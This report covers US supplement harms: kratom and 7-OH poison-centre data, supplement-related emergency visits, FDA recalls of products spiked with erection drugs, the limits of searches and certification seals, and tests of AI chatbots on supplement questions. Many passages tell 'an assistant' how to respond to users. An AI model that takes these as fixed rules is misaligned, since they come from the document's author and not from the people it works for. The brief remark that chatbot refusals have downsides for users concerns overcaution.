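Among supplements, kratom has had the steepest rise in poison-centre reports. Towers and colleagues counted 258 exposure reports among people aged 12 and over in 2015 and 3,434 in 2025, a 13-fold increase. Most of the growth came in rapid rises before 2019 and in 2025. The rate of kratom reports relative to all drug reports doubled between 2024 and 2025.

Kratom still made up only 0.44% of drug exposure reports in 2025. In the Miami Herald's *1,200% jump in kratom-related calls to poison control centers in last decade* (2026), William Eggleston of the Upstate New York Poison Center confirmed the increase but called kratom a very small part of the centres' daily work.

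The 11-year totals differ sharply depending on whether the person had taken anything else:

| | Kratom alone | Kratom with other substances |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure reports | 8,936 | 5,513 |
| Share admitted to hospital each year | 24–29% | 44–56% |
| Deaths | 49 | 184 |
| Deaths per 1,000 reports | About 5 | About 33 |

Of the 233 people who died, 184 (79%) had taken other substances. Opioids were involved in 114 of those deaths. Alcohol was the most common additional substance across all the combined reports (22%), followed by opioids (16%), benzodiazepines (15%) and antidepressants (14%). Men and boys accounted for about two-thirds or more of the reports every year. Adults aged 20 to 39 had the highest rates for most of the period, but by 2025 those aged 40 to 59 had nearly caught up.

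Reports of kratom exposure rose sharply between 2015 and 2025, but the share with serious outcomes changed little. Among people who had taken only kratom, 76 of 168 (45%) had a serious outcome in 2015, compared with 919 of 2,229 (41%) in 2025. Among those who had also taken other substances, the share went from 57% to 60%. Deaths also didn't rise with the number of reports. A supplementary table, *Frequency of reported reasons for reported single-substance and multiple-substance kratom exposure*, lists 64 deaths involving both kratom and opioids in 2020 and 2021 together but only one in 2025, though some 2025 deaths may still be missing from the data.

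About half of the kratom reports to US poison centres (7,287 of 14,449) had a serious outcome, but critics say that the reports exaggerate the danger. Anson (2026), in *Calls About Kratom to U.S. Poison Control Centers Surge*, cites critics who say that most calls to poison centres involve minor symptoms, which is true of calls in general but not of kratom calls. Anson also divides the 14,449 reports by an estimated 5 million Americans who have ever used kratom, and gets 0.28%. This percentage doesn't measure risk, because some people called more than once and many who became ill never called.

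Growing popularity probably explains part of the increase. Towers and colleagues cite a national survey in which the number of people who had ever tried kratom grew from 4 million in 2019 to 5 million in 2023, while the share who used it in a given year stayed stable. That growth is too small to explain a doubling in 2025, unless use jumped after 2023.

### Leaf or concentrate?

A change in the product may explain much of the 2025 surge. Kratom leaf contains only traces of 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), a strong opioid-like substance, but manufacturers can make it from mitragynine, the leaf's main active substance. They sell concentrated 7-OH in tablets, gummies and small bottles of liquid, often under the name kratom.

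The CDC data can't be used to separate leaf from concentrate because the records don't include which form of kratom the person took. Even if a specialist asks, the caller may not know, because the label may be wrong or as vague as "kratom".

Some indirect evidence suggests that concentrates are responsible. Washington Poison Center's *Kratom and 7-hydroxymitragynine poisoning* describes national reports as steady until March 2025 and rising drastically from April. Among people who had taken only kratom, withdrawal also became a more common reason for calling, rising from 87 of 907 reports in 2024 (10%) to 441 of 2,229 in 2025 (20%). Switching to a stronger opioid-like drug would be expected to cause more withdrawal, though heavier use of ordinary kratom could have the same effect.

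Poison centres have begun to count 7-OH separately. America's Poison Centers reported 165 exposures from January through July 2025. Its *Health Advisory* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 593 and reports another 901 in the first half of 2026. Part of this rise may reflect better recognition, since callers and specialists now know the name.

Of people who reported taking only 7-OH, 38.8% had serious health problems, compared with 44.5% of those who reported taking only kratom or one of its derivatives. These figures don't show that 7-OH is safer than kratom leaf, because the second, larger group includes people who took 7-OH, some of them probably without knowing it, and neither percentage measures how many users become ill.

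US law will soon distinguish more clearly between kratom leaf and concentrated 7-OH. EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date* (2026) reports that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) will place concentrated 7-OH in Schedule I, the most restrictive class of drugs, from December 9, 2026. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) added three related substances to Schedule I in August. For solid products, the new limit is 1 milligram of 7-OH per gram, so a half-gram tablet exceeds it if it contains more than half a milligram. If a user pastes in a label listing several milligrams of 7-OH per tablet, an assistant can tell that the product isn't ordinary leaf, even if the packet says "kratom".

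### The 23,000 emergency visits

Hospital data use a stricter definition of harm. *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements* (Geller, Shehab and colleagues, 2015) counted a case only if the treating clinician explicitly attributed the harm to a supplement. Staff at 63 hospitals, chosen to represent the country, reviewed the records of every emergency visit from 2004 through 2013 and found 3,667 such cases. That scales up to an estimated 23,005 visits a year nationwide (plausible range 18,611 to 27,398), about 2,150 of which led to a hospital stay.

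Adults aged 20 to 34 made up 28.0% of the visits, more than any other age group. Children who had swallowed supplements unsupervised made up 21.2%, and people aged 65 and over made up 12.4%. Patients aged 65 and over were about twice as likely as younger patients to need a hospital stay (16.0% compared with 8.4%).

Excluding cases in which unsupervised children took supplements, weight-loss products accounted for 25.5% of visits and energy products for 10.0%. Sexual enhancement products accounted for only 3.4%, or roughly 600 visits a year, and bodybuilding products for 2.2%. Vitamins and minerals accounted for 31.8%, but many of those visits were for allergic reactions or a pill stuck in the throat.

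Heart symptoms (palpitations, chest pain or a fast pulse) were the most common complaint in visits linked to weight-loss products (42.9%) and energy products (46.0%). Together, these two types caused 71.8% of supplement visits for heart symptoms, and 58.0% of the patients with such symptoms were aged 20 to 34. An earlier study of the same hospitals had found heart symptoms in 23% of visits linked to prescription stimulants. These figures compare the reasons for visits, not the chance that a user will need one, so they don't show that supplements are more dangerous than those medicines.

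The industry responded much as it had to the poison-centre calls. In NutraIngredients-USA's *Weight loss and energy products linked to majority of ER visits*, Dan Fabricant of the Natural Products Association called adverse events "extremely low given their widespread usage". If 170 million Americans take supplements, as the industry's own survey estimated, 23,000 visits a year is about one for every 7,400 users. But that average includes everyone who takes a daily multivitamin, so it could be accurate and still greatly understate the risk for someone who takes a spiked slimming pill.

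The study's data are also old. They end in 2013, long before concentrated 7-OH became common, and show no significant rise in visits after adjusting for population growth. More recent evidence hasn't filled the gap. *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use* (Hatch-McChesney, Knapik and colleagues, 2026), a review of supplement use among US soldiers and civilians, concluded that the United States still has no adequate system for detecting dangerous supplements.

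### What the counts leave out

A simple formula shows why a count of reports can't reveal how dangerous a product is:

reports = number of users × chance of harm × chance that someone reports it

Suppose a million people take one product, which harms 1 in 10,000 of them, and 10,000 people take another, which harms 1 in 100. If half of all harm leads to a report, each product generates 50 reports, but the second is 100 times as likely to harm a user. Nobody knows how many users most supplements have, and sales figures for spiked pills from petrol stations are especially hard to find.

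Reporting is also patchy, partly because calling a poison centre is voluntary. Companies must report any serious adverse event to FDA within 15 days of learning of it, as *A Framework for Developing Intake and Use Guidance for Dietary Supplement Bioactives* explains, but consumers and doctors don't have to report anything. A company that secretly adds sildenafil to its capsules has little reason to report the harm they cause.

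The biggest gap in the data on tainted supplements is that almost nobody tests the product. Singapore's regulator found undeclared drugs in 77% of the suspicious products it tested, but American poison centres and emergency departments usually have only the product's name or label. Geller and colleagues sometimes had even less, such as a note that the patient had taken a "weightlifting supplement". In Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Study Finds 275,000 Calls to Poison Control Centers for Dietary Supplement Exposures* (2017), Henry Spiller, one of the study's researchers, blamed weak regulation for contaminated and mislabelled supplements. He may be right, but call records can't show how many of the products were contaminated.

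The most dangerous interaction may hardly appear in these data. If hidden sildenafil and a paramedic's nitroglycerin together make a man collapse, his doctors see a heart patient with low blood pressure and have no obvious reason to suspect a herbal pill. His visit is counted among the 23,000 only if they explicitly attribute it to the pill. If he dies, he isn't counted at all, because Geller and colleagues excluded deaths. The low number of visits for sexual enhancement products is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

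### What an assistant can use

In the emergency study, multivitamins were involved in 33.6% of the visits by unsupervised children, iron in 11.8% and weight-loss products in 10.4%. Iron was the second most common type even though US rules require child-resistant packaging only for supplements that contain it. So an assistant should suggest keeping supplements locked away or out of children's reach, rather than relying on the cap.

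If a child has swallowed a pill of a type that often contains hidden drugs, the parent should call a poison centre (1-800-222-1222 in the United States) and say what the pill was sold for as well as what the label lists. A specialist who is told only that it contains ginseng and maca may not consider a hidden drug such as sildenafil.

When a young adult asks about a fat burner or pre-workout powder, the most useful warning is about the heart. An assistant can tell them to stop taking the product and get medical help if they have palpitations or chest pain, even if they are young and fit. The warning needn't frighten them, because about 90% of the patients with heart symptoms in the emergency study went home without being admitted.

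When someone asks about kratom, the assistant should ask what else they take and mention alcohol by name. People may disclose an opioid prescription but not think to mention a few beers, although alcohol appeared in more of the combined reports than any other substance. Nearly a quarter of those reports were suspected suicide attempts, so the assistant should also watch for signs that someone asking about a combination intends to harm themselves.

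Older people often need different advice. Among patients aged 65 and over, 37.6% of the emergency visits were for choking or trouble swallowing a pill, usually a vitamin or mineral. An 80-year-old who asks whether a calcium tablet is safe may benefit more from hearing about smaller tablets or a liquid than from a warning about hidden drugs.

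## Can a buyer check a particular product?

If a user names a product, the user or an assistant with web search can look for warnings about it instead of relying on how often products of its type are tainted. The search is worth doing because it sometimes turns up an FDA laboratory result, but it can far more easily show that a product is tainted than that it is clean.

### FDA's notifications, recalls and lists

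A public notification is FDA's own warning that its laboratory found a hidden drug. A recall announcement usually comes from the company, and FDA posts it with a standard statement that the agency endorses neither the product nor the company.

Someone who searches only for recalls would miss most warnings. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* reports that 321 of the 443 tainted products FDA named from 2012 through 2016 (72.5%) had a public notification rather than a recall. Searching by company is also unreliable, because FDA named no company for 306 of the 443 (69.1%). The best search term is the product name exactly as it appears on the packet.

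FDA also keeps a page of health-fraud recalls, which is much shorter than its database of tainted products. *2025 Recalls* (2025) has only seven entries, covering about a dozen products, and FDA describes them as "certain recalls". Six involved erection drugs or their analogues. The seventh covered two brands of hyaluronic acid caplets that contained dexamethasone, diclofenac and omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid. The maker may have added omeprazole because diclofenac can irritate the stomach. If so, it would also have hidden a symptom that might have made users suspicious.

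FDA issues these warnings only after it has obtained a product and tested it for the right drug, so a search can't find a warning about a product that no laboratory has tested.

### The recalls of autumn 2026

On September 14, 2026, A&P Creations of Florida recalled two products that contained both sildenafil and tadalafil. One was X10, a "natural enhancement" supplement (FDA's *A&P Creations LLC Issues Nationwide Recall of X10 Natural Enhancement Supplement* (2026)). The other was biQ-FEL, a liquid in half-litre bottles (FDA's *A&P Creations LLC Issues Nationwide Recall of biQ-FEL* (2026)). The company had received no reports of harm. The mixture matters in an emergency because doctors must wait longer to give nitrates after tadalafil than after sildenafil.

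A familiar website is little evidence that a pill contains no hidden drugs, because much of the stock on large retailers' websites belongs to outside sellers. *Two sexual enhancement supplements sold at Walmart and Amazon recalled* (Miller, 2026) reports that both retailers had carried the products. In an earlier case, Walmart itself recalled joint supplements that it had shipped for two other companies selling on its website. The supplements contained the drug diclofenac, according to FDA's *Walmart Inc. Issues Voluntary Nationwide Recall of Various Artri Ajo King*.

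On October 24, a Minnesota company recalled every lot of a male supplement called Ultimate Forza. FDA's *Tonight We Ride, LLC Issues Voluntary Recall of Ultimate Forza Male Supplement* (2026) lists three undeclared drugs: sildenafil, tadalafil and dapoxetine. Dapoxetine is an SSRI antidepressant that FDA has never approved. Sellers presumably add it because doctors sometimes use SSRIs to treat premature ejaculation. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients* reports it in 14 of 353 tainted sexual enhancement products (4.0%). So a warning only about nitrates would be incomplete for a user who takes an antidepressant.

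FDA's *Game Changer Products LLC Issues Voluntary Nationwide Recall of 10 Day Forecast* (2026) reports another recall, on November 12, of capsules containing sildenafil and the common painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). Acetaminophen is safe at ordinary doses, but too much can damage the liver. Someone who doesn't know the capsule contains it may take more to treat a headache caused by the sildenafil.

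FDA's *Eros Apothecary Issues Recall of Candy Power For Man Organic Honey* (2026) gives the clearest record of how long a product was on sale before its recall. The candy was sold on eBay from April 27 to July 20, 2026. The company recalled it on November 12, after FDA found tadalafil in it. The recall came 199 days after the first sale and 115 days after the last, so buyers who searched for one on the day of purchase could not have found it.

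The packet has an expiry date of December 2029, so some buyers may still have the candies. It makes sense for a user who already owns a product to search again before taking more, even if an earlier search found nothing.

### A lot that the company had called authentic

A search can find an official-looking page and still mislead the buyer, as happened with a capsule called Green Lumber Natural Fuel For Men. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *GL Holdings Issues Voluntary Worldwide Recall of Green Lumber Products* (2019) records that FDA first warned about the capsule in September 2019, after finding tadalafil in it, and that the company recalled six lots that October. In August 2025, FDA found tadalafil in further versions. It updated its *Public Notification* (2019) to advise people again not to buy or use the product.

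In FDA's *Green Lumber Holding, LLC Issues Consumer Alert on Counterfeit Products* (2025), the company blamed counterfeits, saying an employee had used real packaging to distribute adulterated capsules. It told customers to check the lot number, which identifies a production batch, and to stop using any packet without the one authentic number.

In February 2026, the company published a longer list of authentic lots. FDA's *Updated Company Announcement to August 28, 2025, Recall Announcement* (2026) lists lot GL01, which expires in September 2027, as genuine and outside the recall. Nine months later, the company recalled GL01 after FDA found tadalafil in samples of it, according to FDA's *Green Lumber Holdings, LLC Issues Recall and Consumer Safety Alert* (2026).

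Inquisitr's *Green Lumber Holdings recalls one lot of Natural Fuel For Men* (2026) reports that the company had sold GL01 through its own website from February 20 to August 31. The FDA announced its result on October 23, 245 days after the first sale and 53 days after the last. The recall came 27 days later. In its latest notice, the company describes two current lots as unaffected but warns customers not to treat earlier lot exclusions or packaging comparisons as proof of safety.

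An assistant could easily have made the same mistake as a customer. If a user had asked about lot GL01 in the spring of 2026, the assistant might have answered that a page on FDA's website listed it as authentic, when it was the company that had made that claim. FDA's own warning covered every lot of the product, so a buyer who followed it would have avoided GL01. If FDA's laboratory findings conflict with a company's assurances, an assistant should give the findings much more weight.

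One FDA page can lag behind another. The 2025 recall began on August 28, but it didn't appear in FDA's Enforcement Report, a separate record of recalls, until February 9, 2026. Someone who checked only that report would have missed the recall for more than five months, even though FDA had posted the company's announcement elsewhere.

### Products that FDA caught more than once

Green Lumber is one of many repeat cases. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients* counted 746 distinct tainted products in FDA's records for 2007 through 2016. FDA caught 28 of them (3.8%) more than once, 26 twice and two of them three times. The share that stayed tainted after a first warning is probably higher, because FDA could catch a product again only by retesting it.

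Since 19 of the 28 contained new ingredients the next time, an old warning is good evidence that a product is risky, but weaker evidence about which drug it contains now. If FDA found sildenafil in a pill three years ago, an assistant shouldn't tell someone with a high pulse that sildenafil is the only drug to worry about.

A seller can also easily repackage the same capsules under a new name, and a search for that name will find no warning. Because FDA often doesn't know who made a tainted product, a buyer has little chance of connecting the new name to the old one.

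### Why an unlisted product may still be tainted

Suppose that, before searching, an assistant thinks a product has a 40% chance of containing a hidden drug. Suppose also that FDA's lists cover 5% of all tainted products. The 5% is an assumption, because nobody knows how many tainted products exist.

Out of 1,000 such products, 400 are tainted and 600 are clean. The lists include 20 of the tainted ones, which leaves 380 tainted and 600 clean products unlisted. The chance that an unlisted product is tainted is therefore 380 ÷ 980, or about 39%, compared with 40% before the search.

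In general, if *p* is the probability before the search and *c* is the share of tainted products that the lists cover, the probability after finding nothing is:

*p*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *pc*)

The exact value of *c* matters little as long as it is small. If the lists covered 20% of tainted products, the probability would still be about 35%. The lists would have to cover 62.5% of tainted products to bring the probability down to 20%.

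The Sacramento survey by Fischer and colleagues is a rough check on this reasoning. Excluding the products that FDA had named barely changed the rate of adulteration, so a buyer would have learned almost nothing from knowing that a product was unlisted. Being listed wasn't conclusive either, since five of the 18 named products contained none of the drugs the laboratory looked for, perhaps because the makers had changed the contents or because batches differed. A buyer should still avoid a listed product, because he can't tell whether his packet contains a hidden drug.

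An assistant that finds no warning should say so and explain how little that proves. "I found no FDA warning" is accurate, but many users will take it to mean that FDA has checked the product and found it safe.

### What a certification seal covers

In third-party certification, an independent body tests a product and lets the maker put a seal on the label. *Leader-Inspired Nutrition* (Lindsey, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) recommends four seals to members of the US military: BSCG Certified Drug Free, Informed Sport, NSF Certified for Sport and USP Verified. The certifiers check that the product contains what the label lists and test for contaminants such as drugs.

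Certification is more useful than a search that finds nothing because someone has tested the product. Suppose the tests would catch nine out of ten tainted products and pass every clean one. With the same starting probability of 40%, 40 tainted and 600 clean products out of every 1,000 would pass, so a product that passed would have about a 6% chance of containing a hidden drug. The nine out of ten is an invented figure, and the real one depends on which drugs the laboratory looks for and how often it tests.

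Which drugs a certifier tests for matters especially with sexual enhancement products. Programmes for athletes concentrate on substances banned in sport, and the erection drug sildenafil generally isn't one of them. A buyer can't assume that a sports seal covers erection drugs unless the certifier's list includes them.

Lindsey and colleagues argue that certification reduces the risk of hidden drugs because of what the certifiers test for. The argument is sound, but it can't show how large the reduction is. A direct comparison of failure rates would be better evidence. Researchers would buy certified and uncertified products of the same type and send them to a laboratory that didn't know which were certified.

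Even a large difference between certified and uncertified products wouldn't prove that certification made the products cleaner. Companies that expect to fail are unlikely to apply, so certified products might have been cleaner anyway. The cause of the difference matters to a regulator deciding whether to require certification, but much less to a buyer, who only needs to know which product is less likely to contain a drug.

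Lindsey and colleagues also point out that certification doesn't guarantee that a supplement is safe or effective. A correctly labelled St John's wort capsule could pass every test and still make a transplant medicine fail. Seals are easy to fake, so a buyer should look the product up on the certifier's website and, where the certifier lists individual lots, compare the lot number.

### Certificates of analysis

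A certificate of analysis is a laboratory's report on a sample, and companies often post one online to reassure buyers. It is weaker evidence than certification because the maker usually chooses the sample, the laboratory and the tests. Many certificates cover tests for the amount of an ingredient, heavy metals or bacteria, and those tests would not detect sildenafil.

A certificate that mentions hidden drugs rules out only the ones it names, as the Malaysian coffee with an undetected analogue showed. In a US case from April 2025, a company called Health Fixer recalled five male enhancement products. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Dietary supplements sold on Amazon recalled over undeclared, potentially harmful ingredients* reports that they were available nationwide on Amazon. FDA's list of 2025 recalls gives the hidden ingredients as sildenafil and two less familiar relatives of erection drugs, propoxyphenylsildenafil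 and chloropretadalafil. A test for only sildenafil, tadalafil and vardenafil would have missed both relatives.

If a user pastes in a certificate, an assistant can check whether it names an independent laboratory, whether its lot number matches the packet, and which drugs the laboratory tested for. It can't check whether the tested sample came from the same batch as the user's capsules. It also can't check whether the document is genuine, but the user could call the laboratory to ask.

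### The US military's supplement programme

The US Department of Defense runs Operation Supplement Safety, a programme created in response to several deaths and many injuries linked to supplements containing the stimulant DMAA. Civilians can also use its website. About 74% of US service members regularly take supplements, according to Lindsey and colleagues. A prohibited ingredient can make them ill or end their military careers.

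A buyer can start with the programme's list of prohibited ingredients. Staff update it every quarter, or sooner if FDA acts or new evidence appears, and include other names that a label may use for the same substance. The buyer can use the list to look up an obscure stimulant named on a label, but not to find a drug that the label leaves out.

If the label lists nothing prohibited, the buyer can use the programme's scorecard, which has seven yes-or-no questions. They cover third-party certification, combinations of many ingredients, proprietary blends and questionable claims. An assistant could ask similar questions in a chat. The scorecard assesses the label and marketing rather than the contents, so a pill with a hidden drug could score well if its label made only modest claims.

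Anyone can also send the programme's experts a question and get an answer within two weeks. This helps a buyer choose a protein powder, but it is far too slow for someone who has chest pain after taking a pill.

### FDA's warning signs

FDA's flyer for shops and distributors lists features that should make them look more closely at a product:

- A sexual enhancement product promises an immediate effect, such as "works in 30 minutes".
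- A weight-loss product has warnings and directions that resemble those of a prescription drug.
- A pain product promises to replace medicines or treatments for a long-term condition.
- The label is in a foreign language but claims that the product was "made in the USA".
- The label misuses FDA's logo.
- The label gives vague information about the company, or none.

Most of these signs make sense. A maker who knows that a slimming pill contains sibutramine may copy the drug's warnings, and a seller who wants to avoid the FDA has good reason to leave out an address. But the flyer gives no figures on how often products with each sign are tainted, or how many tainted products have none of them. The signs are reasons to investigate, but an assistant shouldn't use them to estimate the probability that a product is tainted.

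The surveys of sexual enhancement products gave conflicting results on a missing country of origin, which is similar to the last sign. Products that listed no country contained hidden drugs more often in the United Arab Emirates and less often in Sacramento. Neither result settles whether missing company details predict tainting, because a label can name a country without naming a company.

Packaging isn't on FDA's list, but the Sacramento data do show how well it predicted hidden drugs. Of the 68 tainted products, 65 (96%) were single pills in blister packs, compared with eight of the 34 products without a detected drug (24%). If a product started with a 40% chance of containing a hidden drug, those figures would raise that chance to about 73% for a single pill and lower it to about 4% for a bottle. The search that found nothing lowered it by one percentage point.

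The low 4% figure is unreliable because it is based on only three tainted bottles from one city. An assistant that has already adjusted its estimate for the type of shop shouldn't adjust fully for the packaging as well, since the two overlap so much. Sellers could also switch to bottles once buyers learned to distrust single pills. Still, a user can answer a question about packaging in a few seconds, and the answer may be more informative than a long search for a recall.

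## How well do AI assistants answer supplement questions?

In tests between 2023 and early 2025, AI assistants often gave wrong or incomplete answers about supplements. Newer models do better on health questions in general, but researchers have hardly tested them on supplements. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether assistants warn about hidden drugs when the user hasn't asked about them, which is what matters most with tainted products.

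*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of over 230 million people using ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week.

### Microsoft Copilot and 180 questions

The most detailed test on supplements comes from Japan. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* (2025), Liu, Okuhara and colleagues tested Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web and writes an answer with links. They asked whether each of 30 best-selling supplements was effective against cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and high blood pressure. They put these 180 questions to each of Copilot's three modes between July and September 2023 and got 540 answers. Two physicians sorted the answers into "effective", "uncertain" and "ineffective", and the team compared these classifications with the physicians' own verdicts on the published research.

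Copilot agreed with the physicians 36.1% of the time in its creative mode and 31.7% in both its balanced and precise modes. The physicians judged only three of the 180 uses effective (turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure) and the other 177 either uncertain or ineffective. A program that always gave the more common of those two verdicts would have agreed with them at least 49% of the time, more often than Copilot did in any mode.

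Some of Copilot's errors did little harm, such as saying "uncertain" where a physician would say "ineffective". Claiming a benefit that doesn't exist is worse, and Copilot did this often. It called the supplement effective in 220 answers, of which at most nine can have been right (three uses in three modes). In at least 211 of the 540 answers (39%), Copilot therefore claimed a benefit that the physicians hadn't found. On obesity, the topic closest to tainted slimming pills, it called the supplement effective in 42 of 90 answers, although the physicians judged none of the 30 supplements effective for it.

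Copilot's wording made the problem worse, because it often opened positive answers with an unqualified "yes" but softened negative ones by adding that the supplement might still help indirectly. Only 262 of the 540 answers (48.5%) advised the user to consult a health professional.

### The same questions without a web search

The same team also put the 180 questions to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Copilot ran on, through ChatGPT, which answered from its training rather than from web pages. They ran this test in the same three months of 2023 and repeated it with the newer GPT-4o in September 2024. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*.

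| System | Answers calling the supplement effective | Answers that agreed with the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, creative mode | 29.4% | 36.1% |
| Copilot, balanced mode | 47.8% | 31.7% |
| Copilot, precise mode | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 10.0% | 58.9% |

Web search seems to have made Copilot's answers worse than ChatGPT's. The two also differed in their settings and instructions, so search may not explain the difference. But Copilot's extra errors were mostly claims of benefit, as one would expect from a system that summarises web pages about supplements.

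ChatGPT's answers were more cautious but vague. Of the 360 answers, 336 (93.3%) included a caution or advice to see a doctor. But about 82% contained phrases such as "may help", which a hopeful buyer can easily take as a yes.

### The BMJ Open audit

A more widely reported test covered health misinformation in general. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published it in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 as *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. They gave five chatbots the same number of prompts, 50 each, with ten on each of cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated the 250 answers. An answer counted as "problematic" if it could plausibly lead an ordinary user without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

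By that standard, 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic, for a total of 49.6%. Nutrition was the worst category, followed by athletic performance. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives scores of +4.35 for nutrition, +3.74 for athletic performance and −2.57 for vaccines, where higher is worse. These scores rank the topics but don't show what share of the nutrition answers were problematic.

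Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. One of the nutrition prompts was "Which supplements are best for overall health?", and people shopping for supplements probably ask many similar questions.

The 49.6% doesn't measure how often current assistants answer ordinary questions badly. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and that they acknowledge this may have overstated the problem. They also ran the test in February 2025. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dated from November 2022.

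The ranking of topics may also hold for newer models, because other evidence is consistent with it. *The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence (AI)* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found that they did well on the basics of sports nutrition but worse on supplements. Models also learn from the web, where marketing claims about nutrition and performance are common.

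The chatbots refused only two of the 250 prompts, and both refusals came from Meta AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) reports that one prompt asked for the best anabolic steroids for building muscle and the other asked about alternatives to chemotherapy. Tiller considered both refusals responsible, though refusing can also have downsides for the user. The audit doesn't show how assistants handle questions about sexual enhancement pills because none of its five categories covered them.

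*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide for ordinary questions. It tested four chatbots in late 2024 on 222 questions of the kind that people type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Physicians rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic, with Gemini and GPT-4o in between. They rated 5% to 13% of answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

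Draelos and colleagues also counted an answer as problematic if it left out a critical fact or failed to ask an essential question. A reply about a "herbal" erection pill that never mentioned nitrates would presumably be problematic for both reasons, even if its claims about ginseng were true. But the study's questions covered general medicine, women's health and children, so these rates don't directly apply to supplements.

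### Tests of interaction questions

The tests of herb-drug interactions are old and small. *Examining Real-World Medication Consultations and Drug-Herb Interactions* (Hsu, Hsu et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on questions about taking aspirin with each of eight Chinese herbs. Pharmacists judged four of the eight answers inappropriate: one was wrong, two lacked detail, and one was too neutral to be useful. ChatGPT did better with familiar herbs such as ginseng and ginkgo than with astragalus or hawthorn.

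The pharmacists initially disagreed with each other about three of the eight answers, which makes the 50% failure rate even less certain. Interaction checkers also disagree widely with each other.

ChatGPT did better on the public's general questions about medicines. It appropriately answered 31 of 40 real questions (78%) that patients had sent to a hospital pharmacy in Taiwan, compared with 20 of 40 questions from health professionals.

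These results are out of date because GPT-3.5 is many generations behind the models of late 2026. Hsu and colleagues also didn't ask about the most dangerous combinations, such as St John's wort with a transplant medicine or kratom with an opioid. Testing current models on those combinations would be much more useful than another test on aspirin.

### What newer models score on health questions

The usual test of health conversations is OpenAI's HealthBench. For each conversation, physicians list the points a reply should include or avoid, and an automated grader checks the model's reply against the list. HealthBench has become less useful for comparing the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reviews medical benchmarks, tested eight models on HealthBench and dropped it from its index because it no longer distinguished well between them.

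The project chose four public benchmarks from 388 candidates and added a private one of its own. None of the five mainly covers the needs of patients and the public. The project's best overall score in November 2026 was 49.1 out of 100, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The tasks include diagnosing difficult hospital cases and working in electronic health records, so the score doesn't measure how well a model answers consumers' questions. One of the five is HealthBench Professional, HealthBench's successor for questions from clinicians. On that test, the ten best models all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions.

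Models with excellent medical knowledge can still score poorly on health conversations. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.27 on difficult exam questions but only 23.14 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of conversations chosen to be difficult for leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 42.26 on the same subset. Exam questions include the facts needed to answer them, but someone asking about a "natural" pill may not mention the heart medicine that makes it dangerous.

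Newer models aren't always better. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 on HealthBench's mental-health conversations, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.620. The difference is small but probably not due to chance.

AI assistants are also weak at weighing evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) gave models search tools and compared their conclusions with those of 185 systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question. In September 2026, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a factual precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.45. Roughly, fewer than half of its statements matched the review, and it covered fewer than half of the review's findings. Its combined score was 0.411, up from 0.337 for the best model when the benchmark first appeared.

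Simple information is easier for AI assistants to get right. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a November 2026 study of questions about a wrist injury, found an inaccurate or misleading statement in eight of 44 answers (18.2%) and no harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of those eight answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave none. Few companies gain from misinforming people about wrist injuries, so the same assistants could do worse on supplements.

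### The test that nobody has published

None of these studies measured whether an assistant mentions hidden drugs without being asked. The Copilot study came closest in subject, since its 30 supplements included maca and ginseng, but its questions were only about whether the supplements worked. Copilot typically gave a verdict, described the supplement's ingredients and their possible effects, and summed up. That format is very close to neutral information. But an assistant has much less reason to mention hidden drugs when asked about turmeric for joint pain than when asked about a sexual enhancement pill.

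HealthBench isn't a substitute because, as Draelos and colleagues point out, it penalises an unsafe statement only if a physician thought to list it for that conversation. The same limit applies to omissions, so a model would lose no points for not mentioning undeclared sildenafil if the physician who wrote the list didn't think of it.

*A Framework for Developing Intake and Use Guidance for Dietary Supplement Bioactives* advises experts who make recommendations about supplements to recognise which ingredients are prone to adulteration and to communicate that risk. A researcher could test whether assistants meet this standard by asking them short questions about pills for sex, weight loss and muscle building, and counting how many replies mention undeclared drugs.

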